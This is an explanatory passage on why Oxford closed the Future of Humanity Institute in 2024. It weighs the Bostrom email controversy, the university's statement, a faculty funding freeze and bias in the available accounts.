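By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to the size it had been in 2017. In January 2023 a critic found an email from 1996 in which Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published it with an apology that some of his colleagues thought insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

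Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a short statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had played a part, officials told him it had not, and the university has not contradicted his account.

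The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email cannot have caused it. The email may still have made the closure easier to decide on, whatever officials told Bostrom. Hostility to FHI's subject is not a sufficient explanation either, because the Global Priorities Institute also studied very large questions about the future and survived in the same faculty. Ough described that institute as easier for ordinary academics to understand. This supports Bowerman's explanation and the critics' view that FHI could have done more to get along with its hosts.

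The available accounts tend to favour FHI. Sandberg worked there from 2006 until it closed. Ough interviewed many former members, but the faculty's chair declined to speak to him and the university sent only its statement. His article discloses that Open Philanthropy funds the magazine he wrote it for. The faculty may have had a fuller case than it has made public, for instance about the cost of supporting such a large institute.

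Neither a lack of money nor doubts about the importance of AI caused FHI to close. Its staff considered moving to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics department or leaving the university, but they valued the connection with Oxford and none of these plans succeeded. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, later went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had paid for FHI's first researchers.
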